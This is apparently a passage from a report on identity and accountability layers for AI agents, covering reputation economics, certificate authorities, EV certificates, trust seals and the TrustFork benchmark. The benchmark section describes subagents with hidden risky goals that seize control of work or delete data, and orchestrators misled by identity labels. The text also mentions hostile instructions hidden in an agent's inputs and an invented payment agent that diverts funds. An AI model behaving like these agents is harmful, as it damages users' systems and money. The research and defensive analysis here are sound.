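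The Anchor case involves one agent with unusual instructions, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. An agent told to protect its owner's money might respond sensibly to fines. But a thief can also write an agent's instructions, so the case resembles the situation that worries relying parties. *Guardrails Between Agents* concludes that courts, contracts and liability can still work on the organizations that run agents. In another of the paper's studies, an operator was responsible for the cheating.

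Pressure on owners is enough when the owner decides to cheat, but it is less effective when an honest owner runs a faulty agent. Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murderous employee but could not punish the employee. A careful owner can't foresee every decision an agent makes, and watching them all would erase the savings that made the agent worth using. Arbel and colleagues propose a company-like legal body, owned by humans and run by AI agents, that could hold property and lose it in court. This goes far beyond what DNSid or the Agent Name Service offers. An identity layer probably does more to shorten the harm from faulty agents than to prevent it.

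### Cheap identities

If courts can't reach an agent's owner, revoking the agent's identity may be the only penalty left. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this could work. An authority revokes a misbehaving agent's registration, and other agents refuse to deal with it because they would risk sanctions themselves. But copying an agent takes almost no effort, and the same paper describes how registering a copy would evade the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who responds to a sanction against "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with a 1 percent change to its parameters and a clean record.

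Economists worked out the consequences of disposable names well before AI agents could use them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) includes among its motivating cases a woman who invented illnesses in an online support group. When the members found out and banished her, she joined other groups and started again.

Friedman and Resnick model this as a game in which players repeatedly meet in random pairs. Each player can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history attached to every name. In each round a fixed share of the players, *α*, leaves, and newcomers take their places.

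When players can't change their names, they can cooperate almost all the time, because they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer and escape the punishment. Players can still keep cooperation going if they treat newcomers badly. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, the newcomers put up with it, and these "dues" make an old name worth keeping. The average payoff then falls from about 1 to

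1 − *α* / (2 − *α*)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this comes to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. The loss looks small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

A firm could charge dues to a new payment agent by giving it only small bills to pay for the first year. To deter cheating, the dues have to cost the owner more than a single act of cheating would bring in. In the invented case, the thief's dues were in effect three weeks of honest work, which cost the thief less than access to the supplier payments was worth.

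Reputation can even make cheating more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose owner nobody can sue. In each period the agent either earns a fee *f* on every dollar that customers entrust to it, or takes a share *θ* of the money and starts again with a damaged or new reputation. A better reputation brings in more money, which the agent can earn fees on or steal. If reputation changes slowly, a better one increases the temptation to steal whenever

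*θ* > *f* / (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the value today of a dollar earned next period. In their numerical examples Gatta and colleagues set *θ* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.06. If *β* is 0.9, the whole stream of fees on a dollar of business is worth 60 cents. The agent could take 70 cents at once, so each improvement in its reputation makes theft more tempting. If *β* is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, and a good reputation keeps the agent honest. An identity layer lets an agent build up a record, then, but the record restrains only owners who are patient enough.

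A deposit can make theft pay less than honest work. Suppose the owner must put up 20 cents for every dollar the agent handles and forfeits it if the agent steals, and that tying this money up costs 3 percent per period. At a *β* of 0.9, theft now brings in 50 cents on the dollar and honest work is worth 54. But deposits make honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit never increases an honest agent's effort and can reduce it. Someone also has to decide when the owner forfeits the deposit, which again requires a judgment about conduct. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees because they require no such judgment, but recognized that a fee high enough to stop rich cheats will keep out poor but honest newcomers.

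The $10 in the deterrence example is therefore the price of an identity with no history. One with years of good history may be worth much more to its owner. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating generally benefits the cheat in fewer situations if it must start again from nothing than if it can continue with a damaged reputation. Revoking identities for misconduct would thus add some deterrence even without courts, at least for agents with a reputation worth keeping.

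### Why leave conduct to others

The best-known defense of designing an identity system without revocation for misconduct comes from the web. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was preparing to issue free website certificates to anyone who controlled a domain. People asked how it would keep certificates from phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Aas (2015) replied for Let's Encrypt in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that certificate authorities were the wrong organizations to police phishing.

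Aas argues that a certificate authority has little ongoing knowledge of what a site contains. The content can change much faster than the authority can issue or revoke certificates, and a large site may have only one malicious page. Google and Microsoft know far more because they scan the web constantly. Refusing a certificate also warns the public poorly, because visitors only see that the padlock is missing, whereas a browser that recognizes a phishing page can protect them directly.

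Certificate authorities had no common standard for fighting phishing beyond a simple list of high-value names, so an attacker refused by one authority could go to another. Even the most careful authority's work would make little difference as long as a careless one stayed in business.

Aas's last objection is that certificate authorities were gaining power over websites as encryption became necessary for every site. Once a site can't function without a certificate, an authority can take it offline by refusing one, which is censorship if the refusal is on principle rather than by mistake.

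As a compromise, Let's Encrypt at first checked each domain against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks altogether. It stopped checking in January 2019.

Other defenders of this policy blamed how the public interprets certificates. A contributor to the Let's Encrypt forum thread *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* called the idea that an authority vouches for a site a "layering confusion". Engineers divide the internet into layers that each do one job, and the contributor feared that mixing encryption with judgments of a site's character could prevent the web from ever being fully encrypted. The security researcher Scott Helme, in *Let's Encrypt are enabling the bad guys and why they should*, attributed much of the problem to security indicators that had been given too many meanings.

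### Does the argument carry over to agents?

The point about limited visibility applies well to agents. *AI Identity* notes that an agent with perfect credentials can exceed its mandate just after passing a check, because of a hostile instruction hidden in something it reads, an error, or a change in the underlying model. An identity operator that vouched for the agent's conduct would be vouching for something it can't observe.

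Agreed standards are also scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies ten principles for managing the risks of agents and reports that the practices and evidence behind them vary considerably in maturity. Rules for interactions among many agents are still a research topic. A registry that wrote a full code of conduct today would have to guess at much of it. But this justifies only a delay, and not for every rule. It is already clear, for example, that a payment agent shouldn't divert its customers' money. A registry could revoke identities after a court finds fraud without having to decide harder questions.

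Gatekeepers become a greater worry as the identity layer spreads. If most large firms turn away agents without IDs, whoever can revoke an ID can shut a business out of the market. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits. This would weaken the gatekeepers, but it would also give thieves less reason to identify themselves.

Two differences make neutrality harder to defend for agents than for websites. A certificate on a phishing site still encrypts the connection, so issuing certificates to everybody has some benefit. Signing an agent's messages similarly stops others from impersonating the agent. But supporters promote agent identities mainly as a source of accountability, and an identity provides none if nobody can trace or penalize the agent's owner. The second difference is that Aas could name the companies that were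 already judging websites, and browsers showed users their judgments, whereas the auditors and scoring services around ANS are optional. Leaving conduct to others makes sense only if they police it. Some identity layers do have conduct rules, notably for telephone calls, so neutrality is not technically necessary.

### The privacy objection

The records that help investigators find a thief also help companies and governments track honest users. Flanagan, writing in December 2026, is particularly concerned that services could use agent identifiers to connect a person's activities in different parts of life. An agent's requests can also reveal more than ordinary browsing. Flanagan contrasts someone who visits several airline websites with someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer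 finding out.

Chan and colleagues also warned that services could record a long-running agent's ID, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across websites. Governments could force companies to reveal who is behind an agent, and services might rank users by their records and unfairly turn some away. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that the mere threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers.

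These are reasons to restrict who can see an owner's name, but they don't rule out recording it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs legal redress. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* likewise calls for a reliable way to trace a harmful act to a specific legal person, but only through due process.

Friedman and Resnick offer a cleverer arrangement, the *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. Each person can get only one in a given area of activity, such as a set of related support groups, and nobody can connect it to the person's real name. They explain the cryptography with a paper analogy. A woman puts a letter with her chosen pseudonym into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she has not had a pseudonym before and signs the envelope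 without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. She can then show the letter to anyone. The intermediary knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one, and she can't shed a bad reputation by getting another.

This would stop individuals from easily getting new identities, provided the intermediary can tell them apart. It would work less well for companies, because one person can set up several. It also wouldn't help a victim who wants to sue, because nobody could trace the pseudonym to a name. Revealing the name through due process would keep a lawsuit possible, but it takes time. The delay matters more for recovering the money than for deterring a thief.

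### Unearned trust

Critics fear that relying parties will take "verified" to mean "safe" and skip checks they would otherwise make. They also fear that dishonest owners, who have the most to gain from the skipped checks, will make an effort to get verified.

An invented example shows how the harm could arise. Suppose there are 10,000 agents and 2 percent of them are malicious. The identity layer verifies 90 percent of the honest agents and 60 percent of the malicious ones.

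| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Verified agents | 8,820 | 120 | 1.3% |

Verified agents are safer than average in this example, so the mark carries some information. Suppose that before the identity layer existed, relying parties ran their own check, such as a call to previous customers, that caught 80 percent of malicious agents. At that time, 0.4 percent of their dealings ended in harm. If they now deal only with verified agents, the rate falls to about 0.3 percent if they keep the check, but rises to 1.3 percent, more than three times the original figure, if they drop it because the agents are verified.

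With these numbers, the identity layer does net harm once more than about one in eight relying parties drop the check. The mark could safely replace the check only if malicious agents got verified no more than about a fifth as often as honest ones. Deterrence could also make up for the lost check if it reduced the share of malicious agents from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent.

The outcome is worse if dishonest owners are more eager than honest ones to get the mark. A thief with no customers may have more reason to get an agent verified than a company with long-standing customers. If 95 percent of malicious agents and only half of honest ones were verified, 3.7 percent of verified agents would be malicious. That is a higher share than among all agents, so a relying party would do better to choose agents at random. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites a possible precedent, a website privacy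 seal whose holders were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Dropping a check isn't always a mistake, though. Suppose the check costs $6 and a malicious agent steals $500. Before the identity layer, a relying party spent $6 on the check and lost an average of $2 to theft per transaction, for a total of $8. Without the check, it would have lost $10. With verified agents and no check, it loses about $6.70. The relying party is better off even though theft has more than tripled, but some of the losses may fall on people who had no say in the decision, such as suppliers waiting to be paid. If a malicious agent could steal $5,000, dropping the $6 check would be a mistake.

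The critics' argument is therefore strongest where relying parties misjudge what the mark means or where other people bear the loss. Aas acknowledged in 2015 that many people thought a basic certificate ought to indicate something about a site's reputation or safety, although it didn't. When software checks identities, its designers may make the same mistake. If they write a rule that lets verified agents skip a review, every firm that uses the software will repeat the error.

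### Which premises are empirical

Some of this disagreement is about values, and evidence alone can't settle how much privacy people should give up to make theft harder, or whether a domain company should have the power to exclude a business. But most of the premises are factual claims, and each would look doubtful if certain observations were common.

| Premise | Argument that relies on it | Observations that would count against it |
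|---|---|---|
| Identity records make it much easier to find the responsible person | Accountability | False or hidden records, or records that lead to shell companies |
| Owners whom investigators find often pay more than they gained | Deterrence | Known offenders who keep operating |
| Losing an identity is costly | Deterrence without courts | Offenders who return within days under new names |
| Others judge conduct, and relying parties consult them | Neutrality | Audits and scores that are missing or that few people look up |
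| People read an identity mark as a sign of good conduct | Unearned trust | Experiments in which the mark doesn't change how far people trust its holder |
| Malicious parties get the mark about as readily as honest ones | Unearned trust | Much lower rates of abuse among verified parties |
| Relying parties drop other checks when they see the mark | Unearned trust | Firms or agents that check verified and unverified parties equally carefully |

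Deterrence is the hardest of these to observe, because a theft that an agent's owner decides not to commit leaves no record. Researchers can compare rates of abuse before and after a change in the rules, or between similar systems with different rules, but a fall in abuse under one system may only mean that thieves have moved to another.

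## Experiments on people: extended-validation certificates and other identity marks

For more than a decade, browsers displayed the legal name of the company behind a website if the site had an extended-validation (EV) certificate. Most people seem to have ignored the name. This is a fairly direct test of the assumption, made by critics of neutral identity layers, that people read an identity mark as a sign of good conduct. Some cruder marks, backed by much less checking, appear to have had more influence.

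### What an EV certificate covers

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for EV certificates. Its current *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) require an authority to confirm that the applicant legally exists, has a business at a physical address and is operating. The authority must also confirm that the applicant controls the domain, that it has a reliable way to reach the applicant, and that the people who signed the request had the authority to do so. The process takes days or weeks, and the certificate costs more than an ordinary one, according to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google staff.

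The CA/Browser Forum writes that EV certificates focus on identity "and not on the behavior of the Subject". They give no assurance that the holder is actively doing business, obeys the law, is honest or reputable, or is "safe" to deal with. The certificate authority does check that the applicant is operating, but a company can stop trading the day after the check. The Forum also lists secondary purposes for EV, which include helping to establish the legitimacy of a business, making phishing harder and assisting the police. The two passages, which few shoppers will have read, are consistent if "legitimacy" only means that the business is the one it claims to be.

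In the invented case, an EV certificate would have given the manufacturing firm a verified company name, address and registration number it could use to start tracing its money.

Browsers used to put the company's name next to the web address, usually with a country code. A customer on PayPal's site would see the padlock, then "PayPal, Inc." and "US". A phishing site that imitated PayPal was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in that name, so the defense depended on customers noticing that the name was missing and leaving. They also had to know what name to expect, which was not always easy. The personal finance site mint.com, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc."

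### The Chrome experiment

In January 2019, Google's Chrome browser hid the company name from a random 1 percent of people who used its standard release, while a control group of another 1 percent still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations, and Thompson and colleagues compared the groups' behavior over two weeks. To a user, a genuine site with the name hidden looks just like a perfect imitation that has no EV certificate. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have left sooner, filled in fewer forms or held back their card details.

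| Behavior on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to these sites, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Visits that ended when the user closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome suggested them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
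| Panel of site details opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. For forms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of hiding the name is −0.30 to +0.37 percentage points, so any average effect is probably tiny. The estimate for card details is less precise, with an interval of roughly −1 to +2 points. People also spent about the same time on each page.

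People who could see the name were about twelve times as likely to click on that part of the address bar, which opens a panel of site details. But they did hardly anything more once the panel was open. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people may have clicked the large label by accident, or out of curiosity without using it to decide anything. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

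Thompson and colleagues also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates. They used three measures for each site, so some differences were likely to appear by chance, and only one remained after they corrected for this. People who couldn't see the company name visited one unnamed site about 14 times on average, compared with 19 times in the control group. The researchers could not adjust this difference for how much each person browsed overall, so it is weak evidence that the name mattered even on that site.

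The study has several limits, most of them noted in the paper. Someone who noticed that the company name was missing might have typed a throwaway password, and Chrome would not have recorded that it was a throwaway. Most of the measures combine all EV sites, which could hide an effect on a few. The missing name might also matter more on a fake site with an obviously wrong address, if it prompted people to look at the address. The users were not a perfectly random sample, because people can opt out of sending Chrome their data. All six authors worked for Google, and Chrome's designers already wanted to move away from positive security marks, though the size of the experiment makes it hard to dismiss on that ground.

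The experiment is also evidence against the critics' premise, at least for this mark. The control group, who saw a verified company name, were no more willing to hand over card details than people who saw none. But many of these visits must have been to banks and shops that people already used, and people who already trust a site don't need a mark to persuade them. The firm in the invented case had never dealt with the payment agent. A verified name might influence a decision about a stranger much more, and the Chrome experiment did not isolate such decisions.

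### Surveys and laboratory studies

Thompson and colleagues also ran two surveys about EV displays, with more than 1,800 participants between them. In the larger one, they showed Americans a picture of PayPal's login page and Britons one of HSBC's. Some participants saw the correct country code beside the company name, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. A wrong code could mean that someone had registered a company with the same name abroad, but it made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. In every American group, more than half felt "very comfortable". At most 8 percent of the Americans and 5 percent of the Britons in any group mentioned the code. Some who noticed it were not worried, including one who wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

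The other survey compared two versions of the EV display in Apple's Safari browser, one with the company name and one with only the site's domain in green. Thompson and colleagues again found no significant difference in comfort. They regard the surveys as an upper limit on how much people use EV displays, because a question about comfort makes people more attentive than they would be at home. Neither survey included a page with no EV display, so we can't tell from them whether the display itself reassured anyone.

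Web addresses worked little better in a third survey, of 1,180 Americans. The participants saw a Google login page at an address that began with "accounts.google.com" but belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the site, 85 percent said Google. Thompson and colleagues tried six new ways of emphasizing the real domain, and none significantly changed how comfortable people felt. This is a bad sign for identity systems that rely on people reading domain names, as DNSid and the Agent Name Service would if a human made the check.

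Thompson and colleagues review earlier laboratory studies that had similar results with far fewer people. In 2007, Jackson and colleagues tested Internet Explorer's first EV display on 27 people. It didn't help them detect imitation sites, even after some had been taught about it. Sobey and colleagues found that none of their 28 participants noticed the display in Firefox 3. Half noticed a more prominent version the researchers designed, but only a few seemed to use it in their decisions.

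A study of 40 people by Biddle and colleagues is more worrying. Their redesigned EV display was easier to understand and made people more confident, but they did not test whether it helped anyone recognize the attacks that Thompson's team cared about. A designer who measured only confidence could easily consider such a display a success, even if it did what critics fear and made people more confident without making them better at spotting fakes.

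### A second company called Stripe

Researchers have also shown that a lawfully obtained EV certificate can mislead. The security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in another state, and companies in different states can share a name. Willison reports in *Extended Validation is Broken* that Carroll spent $100 on the company and $77 on the certificate. Safari at the time displayed the company name instead of the web address, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a convincing domain. Another researcher got a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and a browser would have displayed those words beside the address as if the browser itself had verified the site's identity.

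The authority was right that Carroll's company existed under that name. A thief who expected to steal $500 could afford the $177, though the registration would leave investigators some records to follow. Those records can go out of date. The Kentucky Secretary of State now lists *Stripe, Inc* as inactive and in bad standing.

The certificate authority's response showed how hard it is to keep judgments of conduct out of an identity system. Comodo CA revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018, after an employee saw that Carroll had published what looked like pictures of the real Stripe site and an identical copy (Comodo CA, 2018). Its contract with customers forbids impersonation, and the industry's basic rules prohibit misleading certificates. Senior managers later decided the revocation was a mistake, because Carroll's site contained an essay about the weaknesses of EV and they knew of no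 attempt to deceive anyone. They apologized and offered a new certificate. Comodo CA said it would clarify that it can revoke a certificate if a name shared with another company is used for deceptive, criminal or harmful purposes. This is a narrow behavioral standard, and the authority could apply it only by looking at what Carroll had done with the name.

### Browsers remove the name

Apple dropped the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome followed in 2019 with version 77, which moved the name into the panel of site details that opens when a user clicks the padlock. In an explanation published by Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, the Chrome team said that people did not appear to make safer choices because of the display. The team added that the display took up space and could show confusing company names, and that they wanted secure connections to look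 neutral rather than good. They conceded that no single study proved that EV displays were useless or impossible to fix.

Certificate authorities had a commercial reason to object, because the display was the most visible thing their EV customers paid extra for. They could also fairly point to EV's stated purposes, since a verified company name can help an investigator even if no shopper looks at it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had warned in early notes on MozillaWiki that EV did not mean "safe" and did not assure that the holder behaved well, but could help in investigating fraud. Moving the name out of the address bar did not remove this benefit, because investigators can still open the certificate and read it.

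An identity layer could therefore keep good records for investigators and show customers no mark at all.

### What people take the padlock to mean

People paid more attention to the padlock, which shows only that the connection is encrypted and that the site holds a certificate for its domain. In the country-code survey by Thompson and colleagues, between 21 and 35 percent of Britons who explained their answer gave the padlock or a similar sign of encryption as a reason for feeling comfortable, and at most 1 percent mentioned the EV display. One participant wrote that the padlock "makes me think it's secure enough to use safely".

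A padlock in the browser doesn't show that a site is safe in the sense that its owner is honest, because a phishing site can have one too. The research that Thompson and colleagues review found that people often confuse a secure connection with a secure site, especially if they have no technical background. The evidence on behavior is less consistent. Some studies found that many people look at the padlock and understand it, while others found that it had no effect on what people did. One found that people generally distrusted web encryption and seldom thought about security signs. Together, these studies are good evidence that people can misunderstand an accurate mark, but weaker evidence that the misunderstanding leads them to hand over passwords they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

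### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

TRUSTe issued the privacy seal mentioned earlier as a possible precedent for dishonest parties being the most eager to get verified. Websites could display the seal if they met the company's requirements, which were mostly about disclosing how they used personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with about half a million of the web's most popular sites. It used data on the sites' conduct from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each site a different email address and counted the junk mail sent there. It also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

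| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

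TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves, and earned fees from the sites it certified. Edelman notes that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The sites with seals also got worse over time. Judged by their later conduct, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman attributes the decline to reputable early members giving the seal a good name, which worse sites could exploit while the public was slow to learn.

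The competing seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and examined them in more detail. Its members did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine was also slow to issue certificates. It had issued only 631 and later closed the program to new applicants. Careful checks may be hard to sustain if sites can buy a similar-looking seal elsewhere.

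TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that its processes were rigorous, that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. But in 2015 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, approved a settlement of its complaint that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015).

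Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also didn't measure exactly what TRUSTe promised. TRUSTe's rules, for example, set no limit on how much email a site could send. One certified site, which offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy that let it share addresses. A single sign-up there led to 485 messages a week. The site may have complied with TRUSTe's rules, but visitors who took the seal as a general sign of decency would have been badly wrong about the site.

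Edelman found that the seal went to worse sites, but his data don't show whether visitors relied on it, and his other evidence for that is weaker. He cites a study of comparison shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers, and he notes that companies kept paying for TRUSTe's seal when they could easily have tested whether it increased sales. TRUSTe also had rules about conduct, so it wasn't a neutral identity layer. Its record suggests that adding a code of conduct to a neutral identity layer may not fix it unless someone is paid to enforce the code.

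### The blue checkmark on X

Twitter, now X, once gave a blue checkmark to accounts after confirming who was behind them. After Elon Musk bought the company, it sold the mark to subscribers, including anonymous ones, and still called their accounts "verified". *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that this was deceptive design under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million for this and two unrelated breaches.

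*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) summarizes the evidence. X had changed what it checked but kept the look of the mark, so new holders benefited from the old process's reputation. Human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to learn what the mark now meant. X also displayed paying subscribers' replies more prominently, so people saw more of the accounts whose mark they were likely to misread. X replied that people generally knew the new meaning, and it questioned the survey the European Commission had used as evidence.

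The Polish communications regulator, UKE, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) that the law didn't oblige X to verify anybody. The Commission fined X for suggesting a check that it had not made. A neutral identity layer could avoid this fault by describing its checks accurately.

The dispute is still going on. The News reported that X proposed changes to the checkmark in March 2026, and the Commission said it would assess them. The action plan that the Commission accepted in July covers advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the checkmark (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has also asked an EU court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case and that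 the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. If the court upheld the decision, it would confirm that the design was deceptive, but it would not measure how many people lost money because of it.

### When people ignore a mark and when they rely on it

A mark that everyone ignores neither helps nor misleads anyone, so supporters can't claim that the EV display protected shoppers, and critics can't claim that it gave them false confidence. If designers make a mark prominent enough to help people, it can also mislead them, so the checks done before granting it matter much more.

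No experiment has compared these marks, but the differences between them suggest an explanation. The EV display was at the edge of the screen, contained an unfamiliar legal name, and required people to notice when it was gone. People in the surveys mostly judged a page by its content and by whether they knew the company. TRUSTe's seal was part of the page's content. Sites usually put it on registration and checkout pages, where visitors were deciding whether to go ahead, and eBay displayed it to every new user who registered. X put its checkmark beside the account's name and called the account "verified", a word that leaves it unclear what anyone has verified.

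People probably rely on a mark most when it is simple, appears at the moment of decision, and concerns a stranger about whom they know little else. All three conditions could easily hold for AI agents. A buyer choosing between two unknown payment agents, one with a check mark and the word "verified", has little else to go on, unlike someone logging in to a familiar bank. Software that looks up identities for its owner won't overlook the mark as people overlooked EV certificates, so human inattention may not protect anyone in that case.

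### Warnings work better

Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers put less effort into marks of approval and more into warnings that interrupt people when something looks wrong. Their main example is Chrome's full-page warnings about faulty certificates. Many people clicked through such warnings in laboratory studies, but fewer do so in ordinary use, and a 2015 redesign reduced the number further. Warnings don't require people to notice that a mark of approval is missing, and sites that pass the checks show no badge that people could misread.

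But a warning needs a trigger. Thompson and colleagues suggest a domain that looks suspiciously like a popular one. An identity layer for agents could supply several more without judging conduct, such as a revoked key, a new owner, or an identity only a week old. These would catch impostors and some thieves who act soon after registering, but they would not have stopped the payment agent in its fourth week, when its identity was valid and its owner had not changed.

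## Experiments on AI agents that see identity labels

A firm may let its own AI agent choose a payment agent. Ordinary software can check each candidate's signature and records, but the firm's agent then reads the results as text, alongside prices and descriptions, and decides how much weight to give them. An AI agent processes all the text it is given, unlike most people, who ignored the company names that browsers displayed for EV certificates. If a widely used model gives too much weight to the word "verified", the error will affect every firm whose agent runs on that model.

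The closest experiments labeled candidates with the name of an AI model or a website instead of a legal owner. The labels fairly consistently changed what agents chose, but it is less clear that they led to more harm.

### Four subagents, one with a risky goal

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested *orchestrators*, AI agents that split up a job and delegate the parts to other agents, called *subagents*. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents to choose from. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a risky goal that the orchestrator can't see. This fourth subagent may ignore dangers, pursue an attacker's aim or try to gain control of the work. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so any damage has to come from a subagent it delegated to.

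In one task, a user wants to free some disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but the tool deletes every cache folder. Labels mark which subagents belong to the orchestrator's own *family*, meaning models from the same developer, but the researchers reversed the labels for this run. The orchestrator lets an outsider labeled as family run the tool, while the real family member only inspects the script. Another subagent checks the work after the folders are gone, and the task still ends as a success.

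Mao and colleagues made 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, or 1,890 tasks. The versions combine seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three rules about how many subagents the orchestrator must consult. One display hides the subagents' identities. The other six show each subagent's model, family or tier (a top model or a cheaper one), either truthfully or falsely. Eight models played the orchestrator under up to three *harnesses*, the programs that start the agents and carry messages between them, which made 16 systems. Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid. Another AI model scored the valid runs, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

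### What false labels changed

In some runs, another subagent returned evidence against the risky advice. The orchestrator still acted on that advice in an average of 72.0 percent of these cases across the 16 systems, ranging from 48 percent for the best system to 100 percent for the worst.

This average reflects badly on the orchestrators' judgment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because it combines tasks with true, false and hidden identities. It also doesn't measure how often harm occurred. The system that always stuck with the risky advice had one of the lowest harm scores. Such cases also seem uncommon. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3 percent of the total.

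Comparing true labels with false ones says more about identity. These are the results for family labels in the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness:

| Share of tasks | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| The orchestrator adopted its advice | 55.4% | 70.4% |
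| Its advice governed what the agents carried out | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The rows evidently count different things, since an orchestrator can't adopt advice it never obtained. The first row is the most striking, but the later rows are closer to actual damage, and those figures rose by 7 to 15 percentage points. Swapping the displayed model names had a similar effect on who received work. Reversing the tier labels hardly changed who received work overall, though it made the risky subagent the first one consulted in 33.9 percent of tasks, up from 12.3 percent.

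Some of these differences may come from the line-up of subagents rather than the label. TrustFork has four line-ups, such as four copies of one model or a mixture of model families. The seven displays, three goals and three consultation rules already make 63 combinations, and TrustFork has only 63 versions, so the researchers didn't run every combination with every line-up. In the paired examples they print, the line-up changes along with the label.

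Consulting more subagents helped only partly. When orchestrators had to consult all four and one recommended something dangerous, safer advice was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0 percent. The risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5 percent when it did so later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1 percent of cases. Knowing the subagent's owner wouldn't have reversed that damage, though it might have helped a victim claim compensation.

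### When the labels were genuine

Attestation is meant to solve the problem of false labels, so Mao and colleagues tested it as a safeguard. They also tested hiding the identities, and forcing subagents to check the current evidence before each change to the system. The table gives the average *terminal harm*, a score from 0 to 100 for the state of the system at the end of a run, where higher is worse.

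| Harness | No safeguard | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Forced checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised terminal harm under all three harnesses. Mao and colleagues attribute this to attestation keeping the label in view and making it more credible. Critics of neutral identity layers would predict exactly this result, and it is probably the most direct evidence they have, though it is still quite weak.

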